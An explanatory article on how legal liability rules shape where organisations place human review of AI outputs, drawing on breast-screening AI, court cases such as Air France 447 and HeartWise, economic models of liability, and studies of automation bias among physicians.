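# Does legal liability put human review where it catches AI errors?

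## What is a human checkpoint, and how does legal blame attach to it?

A human checkpoint is a point in a process where a person examines an artificial intelligence (AI) system's work and can change the result. A radiologist who reads a scan after software has marked it works at a checkpoint, as does a bank employee who looks into a payment that software has flagged. Organisations set up checkpoints partly because AI systems make mistakes and partly because the law often requires or rewards human involvement. The researcher Ben Green has compiled more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government decisions, according to *Humans in the Loop*, a study by three American law professors (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023).

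Checkpoints require money and attention, so no organisation can put one everywhere. A person can correct an error only at a point where it is visible and they have the time, information and authority to act. Legal liability (the duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty when something goes wrong) also affects where organisations put checkpoints, and may lead them to choose a different point.

### One scan, five places to check it

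Breast screening is a convenient example because AI is already used there at scale. Screening uses mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, to decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women whom 119 radiologists screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The radiologists used AI support for 260,739 of them.

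The first chance to catch an error comes before the software is used in patient care. The American College of Radiology (2026) approved a first professional guideline on imaging AI, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which describes a stage of local acceptance testing. Staff evaluate the software against what their own practice expects of it, either in a computing environment cut off from patient care or with a handful of physicians before general release. Some faults are far easier to see at this stage than later. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries et al., 2023) describes a software upgrade to mammography equipment that tripled the recall rate of a commercial AI product. Adjusting the AI's decision threshold, the score above which it flags a scan, brought the rate down from 47.7% to 13.0%. Someone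 looking at several hundred results together can see that the settings are wrong, while a radiologist looking at one wrongly flagged image sees only a single false alarm.

The technologist who takes the X-ray can check, before the software analyzes it, that it is sharp, complete and of a kind the software accepts. The College's guideline calls for technologists who work with AI to be trained in judging and correcting image quality. A blurred image is easy to retake while the woman is still in the room.

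A radiologist can examine the software's output, such as a score or a mark around a suspicious area, before it takes effect. Sign-off review means that a person approves every output at this point, while targeted review means that people examine only the cases most likely to be wrong, or most harmful if wrong. The College expects the reviewing physician to be able to read the scan unaided and assess whether the software's output is valid. This checkpoint is what most people mean by a "human in the loop", which Crootof and colleagues define as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm. They also call their own definition misleading, because lawmakers who look only at the last decision overlook the people who choose the system's design, training data and inputs, and those who evaluate its results afterwards.

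Later still, staff can check a sample of finished readings, which is called audit sampling. The auditor can use biopsy results and later cancers, which the radiologist didn't have, to see whether a reading was right. Sampling also detects drift, a gradual loss of accuracy that can happen when, for instance, the incoming images change. It is needed even when the AI was tested before use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services, then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 live cases without affecting anyone's care. The live cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the AI's threshold had to be reset.

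The last checkpoint is the complaint or appeal, which the patient starts herself. It depends on her knowing that something went wrong. If the programme recalled her unnecessarily, she will usually find out soon, but a missed cancer may take years to show, which is why the retrospective part of the Google evaluation used 39 months of follow-up.

Much of the control over the outcome along this chain lies with others than the radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, compared recall rates with and without AI and found no consistent direction of change. With AI, recall fell by about 20% in a Danish programme and rose by about 13% in a Spanish one. The review attributes the difference to where the operator sets the threshold and how the programme settles disagreements, rather than to the algorithm. The organisation decides those policies, and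 the radiologist who signs the report works within them.

### Catch rate and false overrides

How well a checkpoint works depends on its catch rate and on how often the reviewer makes false overrides. The catch rate is the share of AI errors reaching the checkpoint that the reviewer detects and corrects. A false override occurs when the reviewer rejects a correct AI output.

An invented example shows why both matter. Suppose the AI gets 20 scans in 1,000 wrong and a reviewer corrects 12 of them, a catch rate of 60%. Suppose the reviewer also overturns 49 of the 980 correct outputs. The final results include 57 errors (8 the reviewer missed and 49 the reviewer introduced), compared with 20 from the software alone. The review could still do more good than harm if the 12 corrections were missed cancers and the 49 overrides were unnecessary recalls, because a missed cancer is much more harmful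 than an unnecessary recall. With other kinds of error it could be harmful overall, so counting the outputs a reviewer changed is not enough to judge whether the review helped.

Ordinary performance figures do not measure the catch rate either. In the German study, radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 in the comparison group, with no increase in recalls. That is good evidence for combining radiologists with software, although the radiologists chose when to use the AI. It does not show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists corrected. If a reviewer agrees with the software 98% of the time, the software may be excellent, or the reviewer may have developed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

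### Who is liable for the missed cancer?

Suppose the software marks a scan as normal, the radiologist agrees, and a cancer visible on the image goes untreated for a year. Several bodies of law could apply at once, to different people.

Negligence is liability only for those who failed to take reasonable care. Lawyers often explain it with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, which Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies to AI. A party is negligent if

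B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If a second reading costs €10 per scan, and would spare one woman in 5,000 a delayed diagnosis worth €200,000 in harm, then P × L is €40 and leaving out the second reading is negligent. (The figures are again invented.) In the example, negligence can reach the radiologist for a careless reading, the hospital for deploying the software without testing it or training anyone, and the developer for careless design. In practice the radiologist stands closest. Crootof and colleagues judge that a physician who goes along with an incorrect AI diagnosis is more likely to be liable than the developer, though they add that the law is unsettled.

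The formula gives an odd result when the software detects patterns that no human eye can see. Htin argues that the burden of checking such an output approaches infinity, so on a strict application nobody was negligent in failing to check it. Courts may instead reason backwards from the accident and conclude that somebody must have failed to take a precaution. Professional guidelines can give courts some help in deciding what care was required. The radiologists' guideline comes with a statement that it does not set a legal standard of care, but the same statement cites a concurring opinion in an Arizona case that treated such documents as useful in determining that standard.

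Strict liability is liability for harm caused, regardless of how much care was taken. Its main form here is product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product. Not every product claim is strict, and claims about design or warnings often depend on reasonableness. In the example, strict liability applies to the developer but not the radiologist. The patient would have difficulty proving her claim, because she would have to show that a defect in an opaque system led to her delayed diagnosis. The European Union's Product Liability Directive eases that burden. As Htin describes it, if technical complexity makes the link between the AI and the harm excessively difficult to explain, the court presumes the link and the developer has to rebut it.

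Enterprise liability falls on the organisation that runs the process, here the hospital or screening programme, instead of the individual who made the last decision. An employer's ordinary responsibility for its staff usually requires an employee who was at fault. Enterprise liability does not, so the patient would not need to single out a careless radiologist, and the hospital would be liable for harm caused by a badly chosen threshold as much as for harm caused by a tired reader.

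Public authorities can impose regulatory penalties whether or not a patient sues. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, so a developer that knew of a series of missed cancers and didn't report them could be penalized even if no patient ever learned the cause. Hospitals and licensed professionals have other duties.

A safe harbour, by contrast, protects a party from liability if that party meets stated conditions. Htin cites a Texas statute that protects developers who comply with a risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or with another nationally recognised one. A legislature could offer hospitals something similar. Whether it helped catch errors would depend on the conditions, since a hospital could satisfy a rule requiring a signature on every scan without its radiologists catching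 anything.

Each rule changes somebody's exposure, the legal loss a person or organisation expects if an error causes harm. Removing the human can change it too. IDx-DR diagnoses eye disease without a doctor's reading, so there is no physician to sue over a wrong diagnosis. The system is covered by malpractice insurance, which Crootof and colleagues attribute directly to its autonomy.

### The moral crumple zone

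In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) gives the best-known account of how blame falls on the person nearest a failure. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can similarly come to protect the technology's reputation, by taking the blame for a failure over which they had limited control.

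Her central cases include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so control passed to the pilots in a mode that lacked the usual automatic protection against a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. When the wing's angle to the oncoming air became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall, so the warning came back each time a pilot began to lower the nose. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

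The French investigators listed several causes, including training and the feedback the aircraft gave its crew. American news outlets opened their stories with the pilots. Some reported further down that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish attributes this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the human pilot a specified time to take over, so the pilot is the only component that can officially fail.

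In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as AFP reported in *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The companies had blamed pilot error, and a lower court had acquitted them in 2023. The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Each company received the maximum fine, €225,000. The judgment is not final. Airbus (2026) has announced an appeal to France's highest court and points out that the ruling contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions.

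So the headlines that followed the investigators' final report in 2012 blamed different parties than the 2026 judgment did. This weakens Elish's argument less than it may seem to, because her article is about public perceptions of fault, mainly American ones, not theories of legal liability. She also doesn't think every automated system produces a crumple zone. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the lawsuits were against the manufacturer and the press blamed the computer. We can tell from her cases that the pattern occurs, but not how often.

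The law sometimes blames the same person the press does. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while the company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Crootof and colleagues extend the idea, suggesting that one could speak of a "legal crumple zone." If liability falls on whoever was involved when a decision was made, a system's designers have a reason to involve someone, whether or not that person could change the outcome.

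### Three claims to test separately

That last argument is about incentives and is not evidence of what organisations do. The claim that liability puts human review in the wrong place consists of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Liability moves checkpoints. If so, organisations should add, drop or relocate human review when their legal exposure changes. Cost, professional custom and a plain wish to avoid harm also shape where people sit, so finding a reviewer at a legally sensitive point proves little.

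2. The places liability favours are not those where errors are easiest to detect. Testing this takes catch rates from different points in the same process. The answer may vary with the error: a wrong threshold shows up in a batch of results, while a faint tumour on one woman's scan may be visible only to the radiologist who reads it.

3. Other rules would do better. Liability could misplace reviewers and still beat the alternatives, if a new rule produced more paperwork or led hospitals to drop reviewers who were catching something. The comparison has to count the errors caught, the false overrides and the cost of the review.

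## Why would liability favour one checkpoint over another?

The standard economic account of liability is optimistic. Suppose a firm runs an AI system and pays for all the harm that its errors cause. Every checkpoint it considers then has two costs, the price of the review and the compensation for errors that the reviewer misses. The firm looks for the lowest value of

K + p × (1 − c) × N × H

where K is the price of the review, c the catch rate, N the number of AI errors, H the harm from each error and p the chance that an uncaught error leads to a payment. If p is 1, the firm's bill equals the cost to everyone (leaving aside false overrides). The cheapest checkpoint for the firm is then the cheapest for society too, and no regulator has to tell the firm where its reviewers should sit.

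Four factors can change this result. Few victims may sue, which makes p small. Courts can see that a review took place, but not how much effort went into it. Contracts can pass the final decision and much of the blame to a customer. Some regulations are less strict when a human is present. Some of these factors mainly reduce the amount of checking, while others change where it happens.

### A worked example

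In an example with invented figures, an AI system handles 100,000 cases and gets 1,000 of them wrong, and each error does $10,000 of harm. The firm using it can choose between two checkpoints that cost $100,000 each. Sign-off review of every case spends $1 per case and catches 100 errors. Targeted review of the 10,000 most doubtful cases spends $10 per case and catches 300. A firm that paid for all the harm would choose targeted review, because it prevents $3 million of harm and sign-off review prevents $1 million.

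Now suppose that only 5% of uncaught errors lead to a payment, because some victims never learn of the error and others decide that $10,000 isn't worth a lawsuit. Without review, the firm expects to pay $500,000. Suppose also that proof of universal review halves the payouts for any errors that reviewers miss, because it helps the firm argue that it took reasonable care. Targeted review gets no such discount, since the firm would have to admit that nobody looked at 90,000 of the cases.

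| | No review | Sign-off on every case | Targeted review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Harm prevented | $0 | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Expected payouts if proof of universal review halves them | $500,000 | $225,000 | $350,000 |
| Saving for the firm | – | $275,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected payouts under strict liability | $500,000 | $450,000 | $350,000 |
| Saving for the firm | – | $50,000 | $150,000 |

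With the discount, sign-off review saves the firm $275,000 and targeted review saves it $150,000, although targeted review prevents three times as much harm. Only $50,000 of the saving from sign-off comes from catching errors. The other $225,000 is shield value, the reduction in expected legal loss from being able to show that review took place, whether or not it caught anything. A reviewer who approved all 100,000 cases without reading them would still save the firm $250,000.

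This reversal depends on the size of the discount, not on the low rate of claims. If proof of review cut the remaining payouts by less than about 22%, the firm would prefer targeted review. The low rate of claims shrinks the savings from both checkpoints in the same proportion, so even if every victim received compensation, the firm would still prefer sign-off as long as the discount applied.

The shield also makes further checking less attractive, because it cuts the firm's saving from each extra error caught from $500 to $250. If a firm that already had sign-off review added targeted review, the addition would cost $100,000 and save only $75,000, even if the two reviews caught entirely different errors. The same targeted review would have paid for itself if the firm had started with no review.

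Under strict liability, a firm can't defend itself by showing that it took care, so proof of review doesn't reduce what it owes. Sign-off then saves $50,000, which is less than it costs, and targeted review saves $150,000. Strict liability still leaves too few claims, though. If only 3% of uncaught errors led to payment, targeted review would save $90,000 and the firm would check nothing.

A low rate of claims can also lead a firm to move its checkpoints if the rate differs between kinds of error. Suppose 10% of victims of one kind of error obtain payment and 1% of victims of another. Catching an error of the first kind is then worth ten times as much to the firm, even if both kinds do the same harm. Breast screening has this imbalance because unnecessary recalls come to light much sooner than missed cancers.

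The discount is the most questionable assumption here. A court that knew both catch rates should refuse it, because the firm passed up a precaution that cost no more than the one it took and would have prevented another $2 million of harm. That is negligence under the Hand formula. The shield therefore depends on whether courts can find out the catch rates.

### What courts and regulators can see

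A firm can easily produce a log with a name and a time beside every decision. It is much harder to show how carefully the person looked. It is also hard to show what share of errors they caught, because nobody has a list of the ones they missed. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, treat the user's mental effort as unobservable and conclude that no negligence rule can depend on it. This is a simplification, because a log showing two seconds per case is some evidence of carelessness, although one showing two minutes is only weak evidence of care.

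Crootof and colleagues use Elish and Tim Hwang's term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the legal and moral blame for a failure. That person is also a "crumple zone" when taking the blame protects someone else, such as the people who designed or bought the system. Crootof and colleagues report that American judges regularly assign liability for accidents involving robots to a human in the loop rather than to the remote decision-makers. They accept that it can be legitimate to hold a person responsible for a final decision if that person had the power, information, judgment and time to make it.

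Some regulations also reward the mere presence of a human. America's 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some medical software from approval by the Food and Drug Administration if its designer intends a health professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently. The exemption depends on that intention, whether or not the process actually relies on a human. Approval is slow and expensive, so developers have good reason to keep a professional in the process. Crootof and colleagues cite Sepsis Watch, a Duke University tool that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its team worked closely with regulators to ensure that it counted as decision support rather than a diagnostic device. European data-protection law similarly places extra duties on decisions that are "solely" automated.

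Involving a person can also make a government decision harder to challenge. In Houston, teachers successfully argued in federal court that their school district had violated due process by scoring them with a secret algorithm they could not examine. According to Crootof and colleagues, such procedural arguments are harder to make when a person takes part in the decision, which gives public agencies a strong incentive to include one.

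These rules affect where human reviewers are placed, as well as how many there are, because they favour having a person present when the decision is made. An engineer who tests the system beforehand or an auditor who samples its results afterwards may catch more errors, but does not make an automated decision count as a human one.

Legal rules can also discourage human review. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept human review of surveillance material to a minimum because it reasoned that collecting and sorting data was not a constitutional "search" if no person looked at it. In medicine, Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau have warned that following a sufficiently accurate AI may become the standard of care. Doctors would then risk a malpractice claim if they overrode the AI and were wrong, but not if they followed it. They would remain in the process but have less and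 less reason to disagree. Liability can therefore add or remove reviewers, depending on whether human involvement raises or lowers somebody's legal exposure.

### The HeartWise case

A developer can reduce its risk of liability by leaving the final decision to its customer. The Alabama Supreme Court considered such an arrangement in May 2023, in a case about a heart-screening programme that HeartWise, a Texas company, licensed to clinics. The software sorted test results by set protocols, so the case is more about medical software in general than modern AI.

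According to the court's opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), clinic staff performed up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise. Its employees entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. No independent doctor looked at the report before it went back to the clinic. HeartWise's representative said that clinical judgment was up to the clinic.

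In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a licensed clinic to find out whether he had inherited the congenital heart defect that killed his father. The report on his heart ultrasound listed the measurements as normal. A doctor at the clinic reviewed the report, and a nurse practitioner went through it with Sampson. According to his mother, he understood that he was healthy. He died 17 days later from an abnormal heart rhythm, which the autopsy traced to a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

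The testimony suggests that the doctor was poorly placed to catch the problem from the finished report, which showed a column of normal results. The family's own cardiology expert said that the programme was designed for people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put Sampson through it. A person could have noticed this at intake, before any software ran. Someone could also have looked at the ultrasound images, but the clinic's doctor testified that nobody interpreted them before Sampson died.

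Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and two doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling on the negligence allegations against HeartWise for several reasons. The widow had complained of negligent interpretation of the results, which was not HeartWise's responsibility. She argued on appeal that the programme was badly designed, but she had not alleged this in her complaint and her experts had not said so. The negligence she described concerned medical care, which falls under an Alabama statute that she conceded does not apply to HeartWise.

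HeartWise's licence left final medical decisions to doctors, which clearly helped the company. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios report, says the company escaped liability for this reason, but that oversimplifies the outcome. The Supreme Court left open what would have happened if the widow had properly alleged negligent design. It also revived her fraud allegations against HeartWise, because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's claims about the programme. Without finding that the doctors had been careless, the court sent the negligence allegations against them and the clinic back to the trial court because those defendants had never asked for judgment on them.

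In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients despite proper use. Bettelheim reports one of its examples, in which an AI product recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may be unable to verify that information but is the last person to act on it.

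### A model in which someone has to check

Economists have begun to model who should pay for harm when a person acts on an AI system's advice. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) study AI that sometimes produces confident but false output. The user might be an engineer deciding whether to build to an AI-assisted design. The user can make a safe choice, which earns nothing and harms nobody, or a risky one, which earns a profit but may seriously harm other people. If it does, the harm also damages the user's reputation, and no liability rule can shift that loss to anyone else.

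The AI advises for or against the risky choice. Its advice is correct when its information is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates. The user can pay for a check that detects a hallucination with some fixed probability, which is the model's nearest equivalent of a catch rate. The check never flags a reliable output, but a user who discovers a hallucination discards the advice even if it happened to be right. The developer can spend money to make the AI more reliable than a publicly known baseline, but buyers cannot see whether it has done so.

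If the user is liable, their decisions about checking are efficient. They ignore a very poor AI, check a middling one and trust a very good one. One of the paper's graphs uses illustrative values: a profit of 4, harm to others of 20, a reputational loss of 4, a 30% chance that the risky choice is harmful, and a check that costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. With these values, the user checks favourable advice if the AI is right between about 57% and 95% of the time. But the developer doesn't improve the AI at all, because it pays nothing for errors and cannot charge more for an improvement that buyers cannot see.

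If the developer is liable, it does invest, but the user may stop checking. With the same illustrative values, the user never checks. A larger reputational loss can lead some users to check advice so unreliable that a fully liable user would have ignored it, and lead others to avoid the AI because they know they would not bother to check it.

De Chiara and colleagues then compare the combined profits of developer and user, which also measure social welfare because the model assumes victims are fully compensated. User liability can be better only if it leads the user to check and the checking is worth its cost. Otherwise, society loses the developer's investment and gets nothing in return. Even when checking is worth its cost, developer liability may be better, and the best rule can change as the technology improves. With the values above, developer liability becomes better once the baseline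 AI is right about 83% of the time, although a liable user would keep checking until it is right 95% of the time.

The paper also offers an explanation for Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers if copyright holders sue them over its AI's output. Accepting the liability encourages people to use the product and gives Microsoft a reason to avoid infringement. Contracts can thus move liability towards the developer as well as away from it.

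In one variation, which comes close to shield value, the user escapes liability by proving that they checked, and the developer pays instead. This can work well if a court can verify what the check found, or if the user's reputation is at stake, because the user then has reason to act on the result and the developer still has reason to invest. If the court can verify only that a check took place, and the user has little reputation to lose, the user may check purely to shift liability and go ahead even after discovering a hallucination.

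When an activity is so safe that the user would follow favourable advice anyway, the same rule makes a check worth more to the user if it exposes fewer hallucinations. Checking cannot improve the user's decision, but it can still shift liability away from the user, unless it exposes a fault and the user goes ahead regardless. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a $10,000 harm has a 5% chance of happening, so the user's expected liability is $500, and that a check costs $300. The check is worth buying if it exposes 20% of hallucinations, because it removes $400 of that liability, but not if it exposes 80%, because it then removes only $100.

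### When users trust the AI too much

Obidzinski and Oytana start from a result that seems to contradict this model. If users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, making them fully liable is best for both their effort and the manufacturer's investment. The results differ because buyers in Obidzinski and Oytana's case know how accurate the AI is. Since these buyers pay for its errors, they will pay more for a more accurate one, so the manufacturer gains from each worthwhile improvement. De Chiara and colleagues find the same when they let buyers observe accuracy. Which result applies therefore depends on whether a hospital or bank can tell how accurate a system is before buying it, and that probably varies by product.

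In the model of Obidzinski and Oytana, the AI predicts whether the situation is good or bad for a risky action. The user then makes an effort to learn what the action would achieve in a good situation. For example, the AI predicts whether a patient has cancer, and the doctor works out whether intensive treatment would help if the patient does have it. The user acts whenever the prediction is favourable, unless their effort has shown that there is nothing to gain. This effort never reveals that a prediction was wrong, but it can prevent harm from a wrong prediction by giving the user a separate reason not to act.

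Automation bias here means that the user overestimates the AI's accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time but the user believes it is right 95% of the time. The user then sees half the true risk of error, so the benefit they expect from making an effort also halves. This reduces effort as much as removing half of the user's liability would. The effect is the same if the AI is 99% accurate and the user thinks it is 99.5% accurate. When an AI is very accurate, even a tiny overestimate can therefore have a large effect on effort. Full liability does not correct this, because the user also underestimates their expected liability.

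Moving some liability to the manufacturer can help only under certain conditions. Users already have too little reason to make an effort, and the shift directly gives them less. It also changes how accurate the manufacturer makes the AI, and users try harder when the AI is less accurate. If users overestimate the benefit of each improvement, the manufacturer has been over-investing to exploit their mistake, and a share of the liability brings its investment closer to the right level. If users underestimate the benefit, the manufacturer has been investing too little, and a share of the liability could make it invest more or even less. The paper gives no general reason to expect that sharing liability will correct the harm from automation bias.

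*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) presents an earlier model, in which users lose attention when they have little to do. Its example is a system that sometimes hands control back to a person, such as a partly self-driving car. Without AI, the person always has to act and causes expected harm of 10. With a highly autonomous AI, the person has to act only 20% of the time, but is so inattentive by then that expected harm on those occasions is 30. The autonomous system is still better overall, with a total social cost of 39 against 50. Making the manufacturer liable leads it to choose high autonomy over a cheaper, less autonomous version. But liability also gives it a reason to raise the price and sell only to the 75% of users who understand their own inattention and so value the AI more.

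### The choice the models leave out

The model of hallucinations and the model of automation bias each have one user, who decides whether or how hard to examine one piece of advice. Nobody in either model can choose among checkpoints, for example by moving the review to an earlier stage, concentrating it on doubtful cases or replacing it with audit sampling. The results therefore concern whether liability leads users to check, and apply only by extension to where the checking happens.

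The reviewer in these models also bears any liability that falls on the user's side. In a hospital or an insurance company, employees do the reviewing, but the organisation decides where in the process they review and how long they have for each case. The organisation may benefit from having an employee sign off and be exposed to blame, and the employee may have no say. These models cannot represent that conflict because they have a single user.

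Both models assume that victims receive full compensation and that whoever owes it can pay. They therefore leave out the unpaid harm that makes even useful review unprofitable in the worked example. They also barely cover advice against acting. Users always follow that advice in the automation-bias model and in the main version of the hallucination model, so no check catches a case that the AI wrongly turned down, such as when an insurer refuses a patient necessary treatment on an AI's advice.

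## When does a human reviewer catch an AI error, and does personal blame help?

In De Chiara and colleagues' model of hallucinations, a check exposes a fixed share of the AI's errors and never flags a reliable output. Real reviewers do better on some cases than on others, and they sometimes reject correct outputs. The threat of blame could make them more careful, but it could also make them suspicious of everything or more anxious to agree with the AI.

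### Ability and suspicion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out faint signals. The theory separates two qualities of a reviewer. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily they call an output wrong when unsure. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to people who oversee AI.

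Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the right answers. The reviewer fixes 6 errors but spoils about 20 right answers, which raises the number of wrong answers from 10 to about 24. If the AI had got 100 questions wrong, the same reviewer would have fixed 60 and spoiled 18, reducing the number of wrong answers from 100 to 58.

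The theory also predicts that a reviewer who becomes more suspicious, without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones, will catch more errors but reject more right answers. The standard form of the theory, which assumes two bell curves of equal width, predicts that this reviewer would have to reject about 7% of the right answers to raise the catch rate to 80%.

| Reviewer | Wrong before review | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Wrong after review |
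|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60%, rejects 2% of right answers | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |
| Catches 60%, rejects 2% of right answers | 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| Catches 80%, rejects 7% of right answers | 10 | 8 | 69 | 71 |
| Catches 80%, rejects 7% of right answers | 100 | 80 | 63 | 83 |

When 10 answers are wrong, the extra suspicion catches 2 more errors but overrides 49 more right answers. That is worthwhile only if an uncaught error does about 25 times as much harm as a false override. When 100 answers are wrong, an uncaught error needs to do only a little more than twice as much harm. A rule that raises the catch rate by encouraging suspicion could therefore help at one checkpoint and do harm at another.

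### What makes a checkpoint worth having

A review does more good than harm if

c × N × H > f × (M − N) × h + K

where c, N, H and K are again the catch rate, the number of AI errors, the harm from each and the price of the review. M is the number of outputs reviewed, f the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects and h the harm from each false override. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm and the review is free, the reviewer who catches 60% and wrongly rejects 2% breaks even when about 32 outputs in 1,000 are wrong. If an uncaught error is ten times as harmful as a false override, about 3 in 1,000 are enough.

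An organisation can make a checkpoint more productive by sending it the cases most likely to contain errors. Suppose software ranks the 1,000 answers by how doubtful they are, and the 200 most doubtful contain 8 of the 10 errors. The same reviewer now fixes about 5 wrong answers and spoils about 4 correct ones. The reviewer also has five times as long for each case at the same cost, which may improve the catch rate. This only works if the ranking is a good guide to the AI's mistakes, because the reviewer never sees wrong answers that rank low for doubt.

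The reviewer also needs to know or notice something that the AI didn't take into account. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time, the reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI will be right in about 84% of cases, so the reviewer should overrule it only with a specific reason to think that this case is different. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) cites a study of a bail court in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. It also cites a more encouraging study, by Grimon and Mills, of child-protection workers deciding whether to investigate a family. The algorithm used only the family's background, while the workers also had details of the call reporting the family. Managers encouraged the workers to consult the tool and trained them to understand what information they had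 that it lacked, and the combination improved the results.

It is optimistic to assume that a reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors and large language models (AI systems that generate text), points out that a second reader improves safety only if they don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. A doctor who reads 90% of all scans correctly might read only 30% correctly among those that fool the software, if both struggle with the same faint tumours. The share of software errors the doctor catches depends on the 30%, which an average score on ordinary cases would not reveal.

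In some fields, AI has become accurate enough that its apparent errors may be the checker's own. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks and found that some evaluations were broken and that the models scored close to the top of the scale. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and automatically graded only their final answers. With this kind of grading, a mistake in the answer key makes a right answer look like an AI error. An organisation that counts every disagreement with its expert as an AI error can therefore overstate both how often the AI fails and how many failures the expert catches.

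Reviewers also need time and the power to act. A commentary that Duke Health summarises (*Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*) lists four conditions for useful review by clinicians: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. If any of these is missing, reviewers may catch almost no errors. The clinic doctor in the HeartWise case had the authority to challenge the report but saw little in it to question.

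### Doctors with faulty advice

Automation bias makes reviewers miss more errors, even ones they know enough to spot. Some reviewers accept the AI's advice without looking at the evidence. Others follow the advice even after seeing evidence that contradicts it. A rule that makes reviewers look at the evidence can help only the first group.

Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors remain vulnerable after training, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model well behind today's best, alongside ordinary medical resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered,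 while the other half received a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

Three physicians then graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which advice each participant had received. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with faulty advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with faulty advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

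These averages cover all six cases, but only three had faulty recommendations. If the errors did not affect the other three, about 62% of first-choice diagnoses were correct where the advice was wrong, based on the raw figures. No group worked without AI, and some physicians might have got the same cases wrong on their own, so the difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice and doesn't quite measure how much the errors misled people.

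Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, measured how well participants performed without AI, and made the AI less accurate as the experiment went on. The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture of the heart sound also didn't match the audio, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

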